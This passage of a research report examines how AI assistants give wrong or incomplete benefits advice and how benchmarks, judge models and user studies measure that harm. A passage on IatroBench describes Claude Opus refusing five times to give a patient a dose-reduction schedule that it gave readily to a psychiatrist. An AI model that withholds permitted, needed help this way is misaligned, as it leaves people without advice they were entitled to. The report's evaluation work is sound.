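The penalty for a refusal should depend on the purpose of the test. Propel is fairly tolerant of refusals when it compares general-purpose models, since a wrong answer could do serious damage. It would penalize refusals much more heavily in its own product, because a SNAP recipient who gets no answer may have to wait on hold for an hour to reach the agency. Requiring one-word answers, as Propel did for Texas and California, makes marking easy but removes the hedging that real users have to interpret.

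### A benchmark for SNAP questions

The most detailed test of models on SNAP so far is Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026). Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, wrote 459 questions covering all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. Its published scores use a test set of 230 of these questions, chosen at random. For each question, SNAP policy experts validated a list of what a reliable answer should contain. The lists total 2,931 criteria, an average of about 6.4 per question.

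In each test, GPT-5.5 plays the client. It opens with a question, such as whether a one-time work bonus affects SNAP eligibility in Indiana, and gives details, such as the size of the bonus, as the conversation goes on. Claude Opus 4.7 is the *judge model*, which marks the answers against the criteria. In its original study, Vals AI ran each model with and without web search, and with and without a conversation in which the model could ask follow-up questions. It tests models added since then only with both web search and conversation.

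Scores from the benchmark's two versions are not comparable. Version 1 came out in June 2026 and has since been archived by Vals AI. Claude Fable 5 had the best score on it, 71.7 percent. On October 12, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led version 1.1 with 76.93 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90 percent. Some of the difference between versions comes from the benchmark itself, because the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 62.1 percent on version 1 and 68.1 percent on version 1.1.

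Twelve models took both versions under all four conditions. Their average scores were:

| | Version 1 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply, no web search | 41% | 28% |
| Single reply, with web search | 48% | 33% |
| Conversation, no web search | 49% | 53% |
| Conversation, with web search | 55% | 58% |

In version 1, conversation added 7.6 points and web search added 6.9. In version 1.1, conversation added about 24.5 points and search about 4.5. The models were the same, so the size of these gains depends heavily on how Vals AI ran and scored the test. Conversation added more than search in both versions, which makes sense for a program where the answer depends on facts that people don't think to mention. In version 1.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly lower with search than without it.

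Newer models do not always score higher. On the October leaderboard, GPT-6 Sol scored 56.63 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59.34 percent, both below the older GPT 5.5 (60.89 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol (66.51 percent). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.64 percent, more than six points below Claude Opus 5. With 230 questions, gaps of two or three points could be chance. Even so, a public agency that switches to a newer model should repeat the test.

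All these scores are the share of criteria that a model met, so Vals AI was wrong to describe its version 1 result as the best model giving correct answers only 71.7 percent of the time. One sample question is about how long leftover benefits stay on a Missouri payment card after someone stops being eligible. Its five criteria include a warning that large balances attract thieves. An answer without that warning loses a mark but wouldn't make anyone miss a claim. An answer could also meet six criteria out of seven and still tell an entitled person not to apply.

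Vals AI would like to sort the questions by what is at stake but has not yet done so. It points out that failing to give a local office's opening hours is much less serious than misleading someone about their eligibility. Only 34 of the 230 test questions concern the stage before an application, and models met about 60 percent of the criteria on them in version 1.1. These figures are not enough to calculate *D*, because the failures include missing details and false encouragement as well as discouragement. Someone could calculate it from the transcripts by identifying the clients who were entitled and marking whether each answer encouraged or discouraged a claim.

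The top scores also reflect conditions few users would accept. Claude Opus 5 worked for an average of about 30 minutes on each question. Someone using a chat app on a phone will probably get a much quicker but perhaps worse answer.

### Questions about UK government services

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) covered far more topics by having a model write the questions. The Open Data Institute, a London research organization, and its collaborators copied 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the UK government's website. Qwen 2.5, a model from Alibaba, then wrote questions and expected answers based on each page, imitating the way people ask for advice on Reddit and similar forums. It also gave each question an imaginary asker with an age, income level and region. This produced 22,066 question-and-answer pairs on benefits, tax, housing, driving and other subjects.

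Eleven models were tested, though not on the whole set of questions. Seven models answered 7,355 questions, and the four ChatGPT models answered 500. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the expected answer. An answer scored well if most of its claims matched and it covered enough of the expected facts. Without example answers in the prompt, average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 out of 1. Every model's median score was higher than its average because most answers were good and a minority were very bad.

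The models almost never declined to answer. Refusal rates ran from zero to 1.37 percent when the prompt contained no example answers. The program that detected refusals wrongly labeled about 0.67 percent of ordinary answers as refusals, so some of these rates may be entirely due to detection errors. A refusal would at least send the person to look elsewhere, but these models nearly always gave an answer, even when they were wrong.

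Some of the wrong answers could have stopped people from claiming money they were entitled to. Guardian's Allowance is a UK payment for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. According to the Open Data Institute, GPT-OSS-20B gave two false conditions for receiving it, that the child had died and that the guardian received no other benefits for the child. Qwen3-32B made the opposite error in an answer to a pregnant woman, which wrongly described the Sure Start Maternity Grant as available in Scotland.

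The benchmark's score treats a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" alike, as claims that the expected answer does not support. Majithia and colleagues therefore did not measure how often models wrongly discourage people, and they did not design their questions for that purpose. Most of the questions ask how to do something. The instructions to Qwen also ruled out questions containing words like "may" or "might", which probably excluded many borderline cases. A model also wrote the expected answers, and human reviewers checked a sample of 100 pairs. Llama 3.1 8B both marked answers and was one of the models under test, so it marked its own answers, as the study acknowledges.

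The question bank is public, so someone could adapt it by selecting the questions about eligibility, adding enough facts to make clear whether each person is entitled, and having an adviser check the result.

### Flight compensation

The same method works for any payment with rules about who can claim, including compensation from private companies. *Can you trust AI?* (Laughlin) describes a test by Which?, a UK consumer organization. In September 2025, Which? put 40 common questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights to six AI tools: ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity. Google showed an AI Overview for only 28 of the questions, so there were 228 answers. Experts at Which?, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked the answers.

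One question was whether a passenger was entitled to compensation for a delayed or canceled flight. All the tools suggested that compensation was due only if the airline was at fault. But an airline that blames extraordinary circumstances has to prove them, and it may still owe compensation if it could reasonably have done more to get the passenger there on time. A passenger whose flight was delayed by a storm would probably read those answers as a no and not claim. According to Which?, Meta AI also gave the wrong delay times and compensation amounts. Copilot erred in the passenger's favor by saying that people are always entitled to a full refund.

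Which? combined its marks for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility into overall scores, which ranged from 55 percent for Meta AI to 71 percent for Perplexity. An assistant could gain marks for a clear answer that discouraged passengers from claiming what they were owed. The flight question also did not describe a particular flight, so the experts could judge whether the assistants explained the rule correctly but not whether they gave a real passenger the right answer.

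To measure *D*, a tester could write pairs of journeys in which the same storm grounds the same plane. In one, the airline has no other way to get the passenger there on time. In the other, the airline has empty seats on a later flight that would have avoided the long delay, but doesn't offer them. A lawyer would decide the right answer for each journey, and the assistant's replies would show whether it discourages the second passenger from claiming as well as the first.

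### When a model marks the answers

Expert marking is slow, so Vals AI and the Open Data Institute used models for most of it. A judge model's mistakes therefore affect the scores. Vals AI compared its judge with SNAP experts on 124 criteria, and they agreed on 80.6 percent. The published breakdown shows 15 criteria that the experts passed and the judge failed, and 7 that the experts failed and the judge passed.

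The judge agreed with about 82 percent of the experts' passes and about 82 percent of their fails. It looks too strict from those counts because experts passed about twice as many criteria as they failed, which gave it more chances to fail one wrongly. A strong model graded by a judge like this wrongly loses many marks and wrongly gains few.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct for this using a formula from 1978. It needs the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of good answers that it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of bad answers that it fails:

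true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Claude Opus 5's score of 76.93 percent, this gives (0.769 + 0.825 − 1) / (0.817 + 0.825 − 1), or about 93 percent. GPT-6 Sol's 56.63 percent becomes about 61 percent. The best models may therefore be much better than the leaderboard shows, and further ahead of the weaker ones.

That 93 percent is very uncertain because the comparison with experts was small. The same method gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 81 to 100 percent. The comparison also used only 20 answers, all from GPT 5.5, and the judge may make different mistakes when it marks Claude Opus 5. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one check of a judge holds for every model it marks. Under its checklist, testers should state whether they corrected the scores, how many answers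 people marked, how good the judge was, and what their confidence intervals cover.

Judge errors are a bigger problem for *D*, because discouragement errors are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound answers. Assistant A from the earlier example made 30 discouragement errors in 600 answers to entitled people. The judge would catch 27 of the 30 but also flag about 28 of the 570 sound answers, so *D* would appear to be about 9 percent instead of 5. Assistant B's rate would appear to be about 18 percent instead of 15. The judge's figures would therefore make B's rate look less than twice A's, when it is actually three times as high.

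The correction formula recovers the true rates if the tester knows exactly how often the judge errs, but finding that out takes a lot of human marking. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it took about 200 human-marked answers to get a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide, which would still be far too wide to measure a rate of 5 percent usefully.

Using the judge only as a filter is often easier. People read every answer it flags to remove the false alarms, then read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many errors it missed. For assistant A, they would read about 55 flagged answers plus the sample, instead of all 600.

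### How many cases are enough

A test that finds no discouragement errors doesn't show that *D* is zero. If the true rate is *D*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent entitled cases is (1 − *D*)^*n*. Testers usually rule out any rate that would produce no errors less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

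| Entitled cases, with no errors found | Highest plausible *D* |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 34 | 8% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

The Public Benefits Bench test set has 34 pre-application questions. Even if they all came from entitled people and an assistant discouraged none of them, its true rate of wrongly discouraging entitled people could still be about 8 percent. At that rate, it would give wrongly discouraging answers to 80,000 out of a million entitled people who asked.

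When Which? later tested five AI tools with 15 questions about personal finance, Google similarly objected that 15 queries was not a representative sample. That is a fair objection to any error rate calculated from the answers, but a single wrong answer is enough to prove that a tool can make that mistake.

Repeating the same questions does not solve the problem. Simpson and colleagues ran each of the seven spacecraft cases that Claude Opus 4.6 had failed ten more times and got no correct answers in 70 attempts. Using the same formula as the table, they calculated that the model's chance of success on an attempt was at most 4.19 percent. That figure applies only to those seven cases, most of which had stopped failing by the following month. Similarly, running 34 cases ten times each shows how consistent an assistant is on those 34, but adds no new households, states or rules.

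Telling two assistants apart also takes many entitled cases. If assistant A makes 30 errors on 600 such cases and assistant B makes 90, the 95 percent intervals for *D* are about 3.5 to 7 percent for A and 12 to 18 percent for B, so B is clearly worse. With only 34 entitled cases, the same error rates would produce about two errors for A and five for B. The intervals would be about 2 to 19 percent and 6 to 30 percent, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

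Only entitled cases count towards these numbers, so a test with thousands of questions may still estimate *D* poorly if few of them come from people who qualify. Estimating a separate rate for each benefit, state or group of users requires enough entitled cases in each.

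## Testing what an assistant leaves out

An assistant that never wrongly tells people they are ineligible can still cost them money by failing to mention a benefit. Suppose a mother of two in Ohio writes that her employer has cut her hours and asks whether she can get SNAP. The assistant gives the right income limit, says she probably qualifies and explains how to apply. It doesn't mention WIC, which she could claim for her two-year-old, or the Earned Income Tax Credit, a federal credit for low-paid workers that she will get only if she files a tax return.

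Accuracy checks usually split an answer into claims and test each one, so an answer that never mentions a benefit can still pass if all its claims are true. Saying less can even raise the score. An answer with nine true claims and one false one is 90 percent accurate, and cutting it to one true claim raises that to 100 percent.

The Open Data Institute's benchmark of UK government questions partly avoids this problem because it also measures how many of the expected facts an answer covers. But a model wrote each set of expected facts from a single page of gov.uk, so an answer about one benefit would usually score no lower for leaving out another benefit that has its own page. Testers can count omissions only if they first list everything the answer should contain.

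### Making the list

The test has four steps:

1. Describe a household in full, including its members' ages, earnings, rent, savings and health, and fix the place and date.
2. Work out everything the household is entitled to on that date. Microsimulation can calculate the main benefits and tax credits. A benefits adviser then adds what the software doesn't cover, such as local schemes, deadlines, appeal rights and rules on *backdating*, which means paying a claim for a period before the person made it.
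3. Ask the assistant about one part of the household's situation, as the mother in Ohio did. "What can I claim?" is a different and easier test, because it asks for a list.
4. Record which items on the list the assistant raises without further prompting.

A mention should count only if the person could act on it. "Other help may be available" should not count, because it doesn't identify any specific help. "Ask your energy company about its discount for low-income customers" is specific enough, even without the scheme's official name.

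Testers will disagree about how much belongs on the list of things an assistant should mention. Someone who asks how to appeal a SNAP denial clearly needs the deadline, but it is less obvious that the assistant should bring up a discount on their phone bill. It helps to keep one list of things that bear directly on the question and another of everything else the household could claim, and to report a score for each. Separate scores distinguish a bad answer, which leaves out items on the first list, from one that answers the question but misses a chance to help.

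### Recall by count and by money

*Recall* is the share of the items on the list that an answer raises. Testers can calculate it in two ways:

recall by count = number of entitlements raised / number the household has

recall by value = yearly value of entitlements raised / yearly value of all of them

Suppose a household has five entitlements, and the answer names the three smallest.

| Entitlement | Worth per year | Named in the answer? |
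|---|---|---|
| A | $3,600 | No |
| B | $1,800 | No |
| C | $900 | Yes |
| D | $400 | Yes |
| E | $300 | Yes |
| **Total** | **$7,000** | **3 of 5, worth $1,600** |

Recall is 60 percent by count but only 23 percent by value. An answer naming just A and B would have lower recall by count, at 40 percent, but much higher recall by value, at 77 percent. Value is usually the better guide to the size of the harm. The count is still worth publishing, because some entitlements have no obvious monetary value and a small payment can matter a lot to a poor household.

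The values of benefits can't always be added together, because one benefit may reduce another, a household may have to choose between two, or a benefit may be open only to people who already receive a different one. If C required the household to be receiving A, the answer above would lead to only $700, and recall by value would be 10 percent. The safest method is to run the household through the microsimulation three times: with no claims, with the claims the answer mentioned, and with the best combination of claims. Recall by value is then the gain from the second run divided by the gain from the third, with both gains measured against the first run.

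Averaging recall across households can hide how much money an assistant's answers leave out. Suppose a second household has one entitlement, worth $300, and the assistant mentions it. The average recall by value across the two households is about 61 percent, but the assistant has mentioned only $1,900 of the $7,300 available, or 26 percent. This pooled percentage is the one to use for measuring the money left out, since the average describes how a typical household fares.

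Deadlines, backdating and appeal rights need their own rows. If B can be backdated for three months, an answer that names B but not the backdating leaves out a one-off payment of $450. A claimant who misses a deadline can lose the whole entitlement. An appeal is worth roughly the disputed amount multiplied by the chance of winning. Since that chance is often a guess, it may be better to record only whether the answer mentioned the right to appeal.

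### What PolicyBench measures

PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) is the largest public test of whether models can work out a household's entitlements. PolicyEngine is a nonprofit that maintains free tax and benefit software, which *policyengine* (Ahmadi and Volk, 2026) presents as a microsimulation tool. In PolicyBench, a model receives a description of a household and has to calculate specific amounts, such as its federal tax or its benefits. The test then compares the model's answers with the software's results. The models get no tools, so they rely on what they learned in training.

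The snapshot of September 30, 2026 covers 46 models, 100 US households and 18 outputs, including federal and state taxes, tax credits, benefits and health coverage under 2026 rules. For WIC, the model only has to determine whether each person is eligible. GPT-6 Sol came first, with 95.0 percent of its answers exactly right, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 93.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol with 93.6 percent. Running GPT-6 Sol on all 100 households cost less than three dollars.

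The households come from an enhanced version of the Current Population Survey. That survey misses many people's benefits, but this matters little because the model judges each household as described, so the description only has to be realistic. Errors in the software's rules matter more. The documentation for PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* calls its answer key "reference outputs, not administrative truth", and an agency might decide some of these cases differently. The wording can also mislead a model. For example, PolicyBench leaves out each household's total net worth because a model might treat home equity or a pension as savings that count toward SNAP's asset limit.

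For research on lost claims, the worst error on this test is a zero where the household was entitled to something, but the exact-match score counts it the same as any other error. A model that scores 95 percent gets about one answer in twenty wrong, and those errors could be tax bills that are off by a few dollars or food benefits worth thousands that the model put at zero. Correct zeros can also raise the score and hide the wrong ones, just as an assistant that tells everyone they aren't entitled can score well on accuracy when few people are. A better measure would cover only the cases where the reference amount is above zero, and report how many the model put at zero and how much money they were worth in total.

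An early pilot shows why this matters but not how common it is. *PolicyBench v2* (Ghenis, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 got 80 percent of its amounts within 10 percent of the reference but missed SNAP entirely. The pilot covered three programs for five households, giving 15 answers. A larger run in February 2026 used 100 invented households and 14 outputs. Without tools, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, came within 10 percent of the reference 72.3 percent of the time. The outputs and scoring have changed since, so the rise to 95 percent isn't a clean measure of progress.

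In the February run, models that could use PolicyEngine's software also scored 100 percent for accuracy. That result was almost guaranteed, because the reference amounts came from the same software and the test took the amount straight from the software's output without checking what the model wrote. The test also filled in any household details the model left out. Users read the model's reply, so the test would need to score that.

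The prompts in PolicyBench name each amount to be calculated, but a person who has never heard of WIC won't ask about it. A model could calculate every benefit correctly when asked and still mention none of them to the mother in Ohio. Results from another benchmark give some reason to expect such a gap. GPT-6 Sol leads PolicyBench but met only about 57 percent of the criteria on the SNAP benchmark from Vals AI. Claude Opus 5 led the SNAP benchmark in October but came twentieth on PolicyBench with 84.0 percent, or 90.0 percent when PolicyEngine reran it with extended reasoning on. The tests differ in too many ways to say why the order changed, but a model's calculation score is a poor guide to how complete its advice will be.

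A tester could use PolicyEngine's households to check what a model leaves out. For each household, the tester would write an opening question, such as one about a lost job or a new baby, and let the model reply freely. The tester would then compare the reply with a list of the entitlements that have a positive reference amount, to which an adviser would have added deadlines and local schemes. Asking directly about each missing item afterwards would show whether the model lacked the information or had it but left it out.

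### Omissions in medical advice

Medical researchers have gone further in scoring omissions separately from wrong advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) uses 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Eight AI models proposed both good and bad actions for these cases. The researchers merged the proposals into a list of 4,249 actions, and three doctors rated each one from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counted as an omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counted as wrong advice.

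The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 percent, depending on the model, and omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues calculated recall much like recall by value, but took the weights from the doctors' ratings. Missing a severe item counted 24 times as much as missing a mild one, and a partly correct recommendation received half credit.

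The 80 percent figure shouldn't be applied to benefits advice, because it depends on what the doctors put on the list and on a strict AI marker, which often counted an action as missing when the model had implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a model might reasonably leave to the doctor. The method is more useful for benefits advice than the figure. A benefits list can measure harm in money, where the doctors had to rate severity, and it can include plausible but wrong items as well as right ones, so that one test measures both omissions and wrong suggestions. Asking several models to propose items is an easy way to start, but researchers also have to check the list against the benefit rules, because assistants probably leave out the obscure entitlements that no model proposes.

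Wu and colleagues also scored a plan of doing nothing. It carried a risk of severe harm in 37 percent of cases, more than any model did. Similarly, an answer that mentions $1,600 out of $7,000 is better than no answer if the person would otherwise have claimed nothing.

A second medical study shows how easily a marking scheme can miss omissions. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) has 60 scenarios, each with a list of six to eight critical actions. Caution was the right answer in six scenarios, but in the other 54 it could leave someone in danger. For example, one patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left and no doctor willing to prescribe more. Claude Opus warned the patient not to stop suddenly and suggested ways to find a prescriber, but it refused all five times to give a schedule for reducing the dose. It gave one every time when the question came from a psychiatrist.

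Gringras had two AI models mark the answers for omissions. One checked each critical action, and the other gave an overall score. Of the 551 answers in which the first found a harmful omission, the second found none in 477, or 86.6 percent. A better marker wouldn't necessarily fix this, because two doctors who used the overall scale agreed with the second model about as well as they agreed with each other. Any answer that offered the patient a workable way forward got a perfect score on that scale. Advice to "contact your local benefits office" might earn full marks on a similar scale without naming any entitlement.

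Even the item-by-item marking was inconsistent. The first model labeled 329 answers as covering every critical action, but in 98 of them it had marked at least one action as missed. Testers should therefore calculate the overall result from the item marks themselves, not ask the model for it.

The comparison between patient and psychiatrist suggests another way to test benefits advice. A tester could describe the same household to an assistant twice, once as a claimant and once as an adviser asking on a client's behalf. If the assistant mentions an entitlement only to the adviser, it left out of the claimant's answer something it could have supplied. The two questions should otherwise be identical, whereas in Gringras's pairs the wording and some clinical details also changed.

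### Long answers

An assistant could get perfect recall by listing every benefit in the country. Few people would read to the end, and those who did might apply for benefits they had no chance of getting. Rewarding only recall would push developers toward answers like this, so a test must also score relevance and order.

*Precision* is the share of the entitlements an answer names that the household has. Order is harder to score, but a simple measure is how much of the money the household is entitled to comes from the first few items. The table shows both measures for the household with $7,000 in entitlements, using the first three items to score order.

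| Answer | Recall by count | Recall by value | Precision | Value in first three items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the three smallest | 60% | 23% | 100% | 23% |
| Names the two largest | 40% | 77% | 100% | 77% |
| Names 20 programs, with the household's five first and the largest at the top | 100% | 100% | 25% | 90% |
| Names 20 programs in alphabetical order, with only E in the first three | 100% | 100% | 25% | 4% |

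The last two answers have the same recall, but the fourth would be nearly useless to someone who stopped reading after three items. The answer naming the two largest benefits is probably better for most people than either of them. The cutoff of three is arbitrary, and testers could choose a better one by showing people real answers and asking which benefits they remember.

Wu and colleagues checked whether long answers had an unfair advantage by reducing the recall of models that wrote more than the longest expert answer. The ranking of models hardly changed, but this doesn't show that readers notice everything in a long answer. In the same study, doctors who consulted GPT-5.4 often left its good recommendations out of their own plans. The doctors may have disagreed with these recommendations or overlooked them. Someone reading about benefits on a phone could overlook just as much.

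### Questions the assistant doesn't ask

People leave facts out of their questions because they don't know the rules depend on them. If entitlement A, worth $3,600, is for households with a disabled member, and the person asking hasn't mentioned a disability, the assistant can't know they qualify. It could still ask about disability, or write "if anyone in your household has a disability, you may also get A". If it does neither, it has made an omission error worth $3,600.

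The tester marks the facts in each household's description that would change what the household can claim, and leaves them out of the opening question. The score is the share of those facts that the assistant asks about or covers with a conditional answer. It makes sense to count unnecessary questions too, since someone who faces twenty of them may give up.

*TaxBench*, from Columbia University's DAPLab research lab, uses this design for US tax returns. In each scenario, the AI model receives some of the taxpayer's facts at the start and has to request the rest from a simulated taxpayer. According to DAPLab, the simulated taxpayer answers only the specific question asked, so the model learns nothing from a vague request for more information. DAPLab then compares the finished return with a correct one. A model could still produce the right return by guessing, so a test of benefits advice should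 also record which questions the assistant asked.

A simulated person who volunteers every relevant detail will hide an assistant's failure to ask. In both versions of Vals AI's SNAP benchmark, letting models hold a conversation raised their average scores by more than web search did, but that gain comes both from asking good questions and from simply hearing more from the client. A simulated person who always understands the question is also too helpful. Someone with severe arthritis might answer no to "Do you have a disability?" but yes to "Do you need help washing or dressing?" Some of the test's simulated people should therefore misunderstand official terms, as real claimants do.

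## Measuring whether people follow the answer

Some people will check a discouraging answer or apply anyway, so counting lost claims requires an estimate of how often people follow such answers. The best evidence so far comes from people who advise claimants, not from claimants themselves.

### An experiment with caseworkers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested how a chatbot's suggestions affect caseworkers who help people apply for SNAP. The 125 caseworkers came from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles and had about four years' experience on average. They don't decide claims, but they help clients judge whether it makes sense to apply, so a caseworker who believes a chatbot's wrong "no" can pass it on to a client.

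Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP in California. The researchers asked them not to use Google or a chatbot of their own. The questions came from a set of 770, based on common mistakes by the agencies that run SNAP. GPT-4 drafted the questions, and at least two SNAP auditors checked each answer.

The 31 caseworkers in the control group saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggestion beside each question, which appeared gradually as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance and controlled how many were wrong, from none to 21 out of 45, so the simulated chatbots were between 53 and 100 percent accurate.

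| Suggestions shown | Caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 49.0% |
| 53–73% accurate | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% accurate | 17 | 73.2% |
| 96–100% accurate | 51 | 76.3% |

The best suggestions raised caseworkers' average score by 27.3 percentage points, and even the worst chatbots raised it by 8. But the average can rise even if caseworkers do worse on the questions the chatbot got wrong, which are the ones that matter for discouragement. The experiment used 89 of the 770 questions, and the researchers had a wrong suggestion for 35 of them. The table shows how often caseworkers answered those 35 correctly. The last column shows the drop after a wrong suggestion as a share of the score without one.

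| Questions | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 18.5% | 72.9% | 51% |
| 4 easy | 75.0% | 29.7% | 85.4% | 60% |
| 11 medium | 53.9% | 22.2% | 79.1% | 59% |
| 20 hard | 22.4% | 13.2% | 67.7% | 41% |

Wrong suggestions thus lowered accuracy by 19.5 points. The paper's text gives 18, which matches the figure for caseworkers who passed an attention check. The text also puts the fall in accuracy on easy questions at about two-thirds. That fall was 60 percent among all caseworkers and 70 percent among those who passed the check, and both figures are based on four questions.

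The last column is the closest available to the figure needed here. Assuming wrong suggestions never helped anyone, about half of the caseworkers who would have answered correctly on their own answered incorrectly after seeing one. Guessing among four or five options would be right 20 to 25 percent of the time, so caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion did slightly worse than chance.

The caseworkers also couldn't tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between a chatbot's accuracy and how accurate they thought it was was almost zero (0.04). They said they had followed about 70 percent of the suggestions, and they agreed with inaccurate chatbots about as often as with accurate ones. Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

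Participants also ignored many good suggestions, answering only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly even when every suggestion was correct. So an assistant that correctly tells people to apply will fail to persuade some of them.

### From caseworkers to claimants

Gosciak and colleagues do not separate a wrong "no" from a wrong "yes" in their main results or appendix. Many of the questions were not about whether someone qualifies. The most common topic was the deduction for medical expenses, which lowers the income that counts and so can raise the benefit. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment. The answer is yes only if the client is older or disabled. A wrong "no" there would usually reduce the benefit without ending the claim.

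The researchers have posted their data and code, so a SNAP expert could label each of the 35 wrong suggestions as a wrong "yes" or a wrong "no" and rerun the comparison. This would be worth doing because the two errors may not be equally persuasive. Someone who doubts a "yes" can apply and find out, but someone who half-believes a "no" may feel that applying is a waste of time.

Claimants could be easier or harder to mislead than caseworkers, because they usually know less about the rules but know their own circumstances and have their own money at stake. The wrong suggestions may also have been unusually convincing, since the researchers picked the most plausible one they had for each question. The suggestions included no links to the rules, and caseworkers couldn't ask a follow-up question.

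In real work, a caseworker also has to decide to open the chatbot. Nava, the company whose chatbot inspired the experiment, ran a 14-week pilot of the real product with 61 caseworkers. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that about 65 percent of those with access used it, that they sent an average of 14 prompts each, and that use declined over time. The quiz therefore measures how people react to a suggestion once they see it. It had no real clients, so it can't show whether anyone lost a claim.

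### Who checks the answer

Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, interviewed ten people who had been rejected for SNAP at least once. Each tried a chatbot built on GPT-4o and Indiana's policy manual, then discussed whether they would rely on it. Five accepted its answers without wanting to check them. Others said they would look for the official website or call the SNAP office. One worried that an AI system would be "more likely to deny people", and another preferred caseworkers despite bad experiences with them.

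Ten participants are too few to estimate a rate. They came from a Reddit forum about SNAP, and nine had at least a bachelor's degree. All had already applied at least once, so the sample leaves out people who give up before applying. Still, five were ready to accept the chatbot's answer even though the researchers had warned everyone that it could be wrong.

Larger surveys suggest that most people use more than one source. JUSTICE, a UK legal charity, surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026. Its *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the past two years, and 233 of those had asked a chatbot for help. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* found that only 6 percent of the chatbot users relied on AI alone. Many also used search engines, government websites, advice centers or family.

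That is only partly reassuring. People in a dispute already know that they have a problem, whereas someone who asks whether they qualify for a benefit may take "no" as the end of the matter. A second source can also contain the same mistake as the first, as Alaska's outdated web page on SNAP savings limits would. And some people see no need to check. In a survey by Which?, 34 percent of respondents believed that AI draws on authoritative sources.

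The reasons given for an answer probably also affect whether people follow it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. Wrong answers about benefits often come with plausible reasons. For example, GPT-3.5's reply about the $10,000 in savings cited a real asset limit.

### What people tell the chatbot

Medicine offers better evidence on what happens when ordinary people consult a chatbot, and deciding whether to seek care is similar to deciding whether to make a claim. In a 2026 poll cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), 41 percent of Americans who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

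Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults short descriptions of an illness and asked which conditions might be relevant and what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had decided the right answers beforehand. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and health websites.

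When the models received the full description, they named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. In conversations with participants they did so only about 69 percent of the time, and the participants listed one in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. So the rate fell by roughly 26 points because the models didn't receive the facts or misinterpreted them, and by at least 34 more because participants didn't list conditions the models had named. Chatbot users chose the right course of action no more often than the control group, and both groups tended to underestimate how serious the illness was.

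The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message left out information the model needed, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Two people described the same brain hemorrhage in similar terms and got opposite advice. According to Riddle (2026) in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, the one who mentioned the worst headache they had ever had was told to go to the emergency room, and the other was told to take aspirin and stay home.

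Users may also include other people's opinions in their questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health in which some cases mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, these mentions raised the odds of a changed recommendation nearly twelvefold (95 percent confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), mostly toward less urgent care. A benefits test could do the same by adding "my brother says we earn too much" to half of the questions.

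Bean and colleagues also repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. The simulated people chose the right course of action 57.3 percent of the time, compared with about 43 percent for real people. Their scores only weakly predicted which cases real people would find hard to act on, and didn't predict which they would find hard when naming conditions. Simulated claimants are a cheap way to test an assistant's answers, but a poor guide to what real claimants will do.

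The models in this experiment date from 2024, and OpenAI says it has since fixed some of the problems. Newer models may well ask better questions, which would help when people leave out facts, but not necessarily when they read the advice and don't use it.

### A study with claimants

None of these experiments gives a wrong "no" to people who are entitled to a benefit. A study could do this with *vignettes* (short written cases), as follows.

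**Participants.** Through places such as food banks and advice centers, the researchers recruit people who are entitled to a benefit but don't receive it. Benefits advisers confirm each person's entitlement before they take part. A paid online panel would be cheaper, but many of its members have never waited an hour on hold to a benefits office or felt embarrassed about asking for help, and both experiences affect whether people apply.

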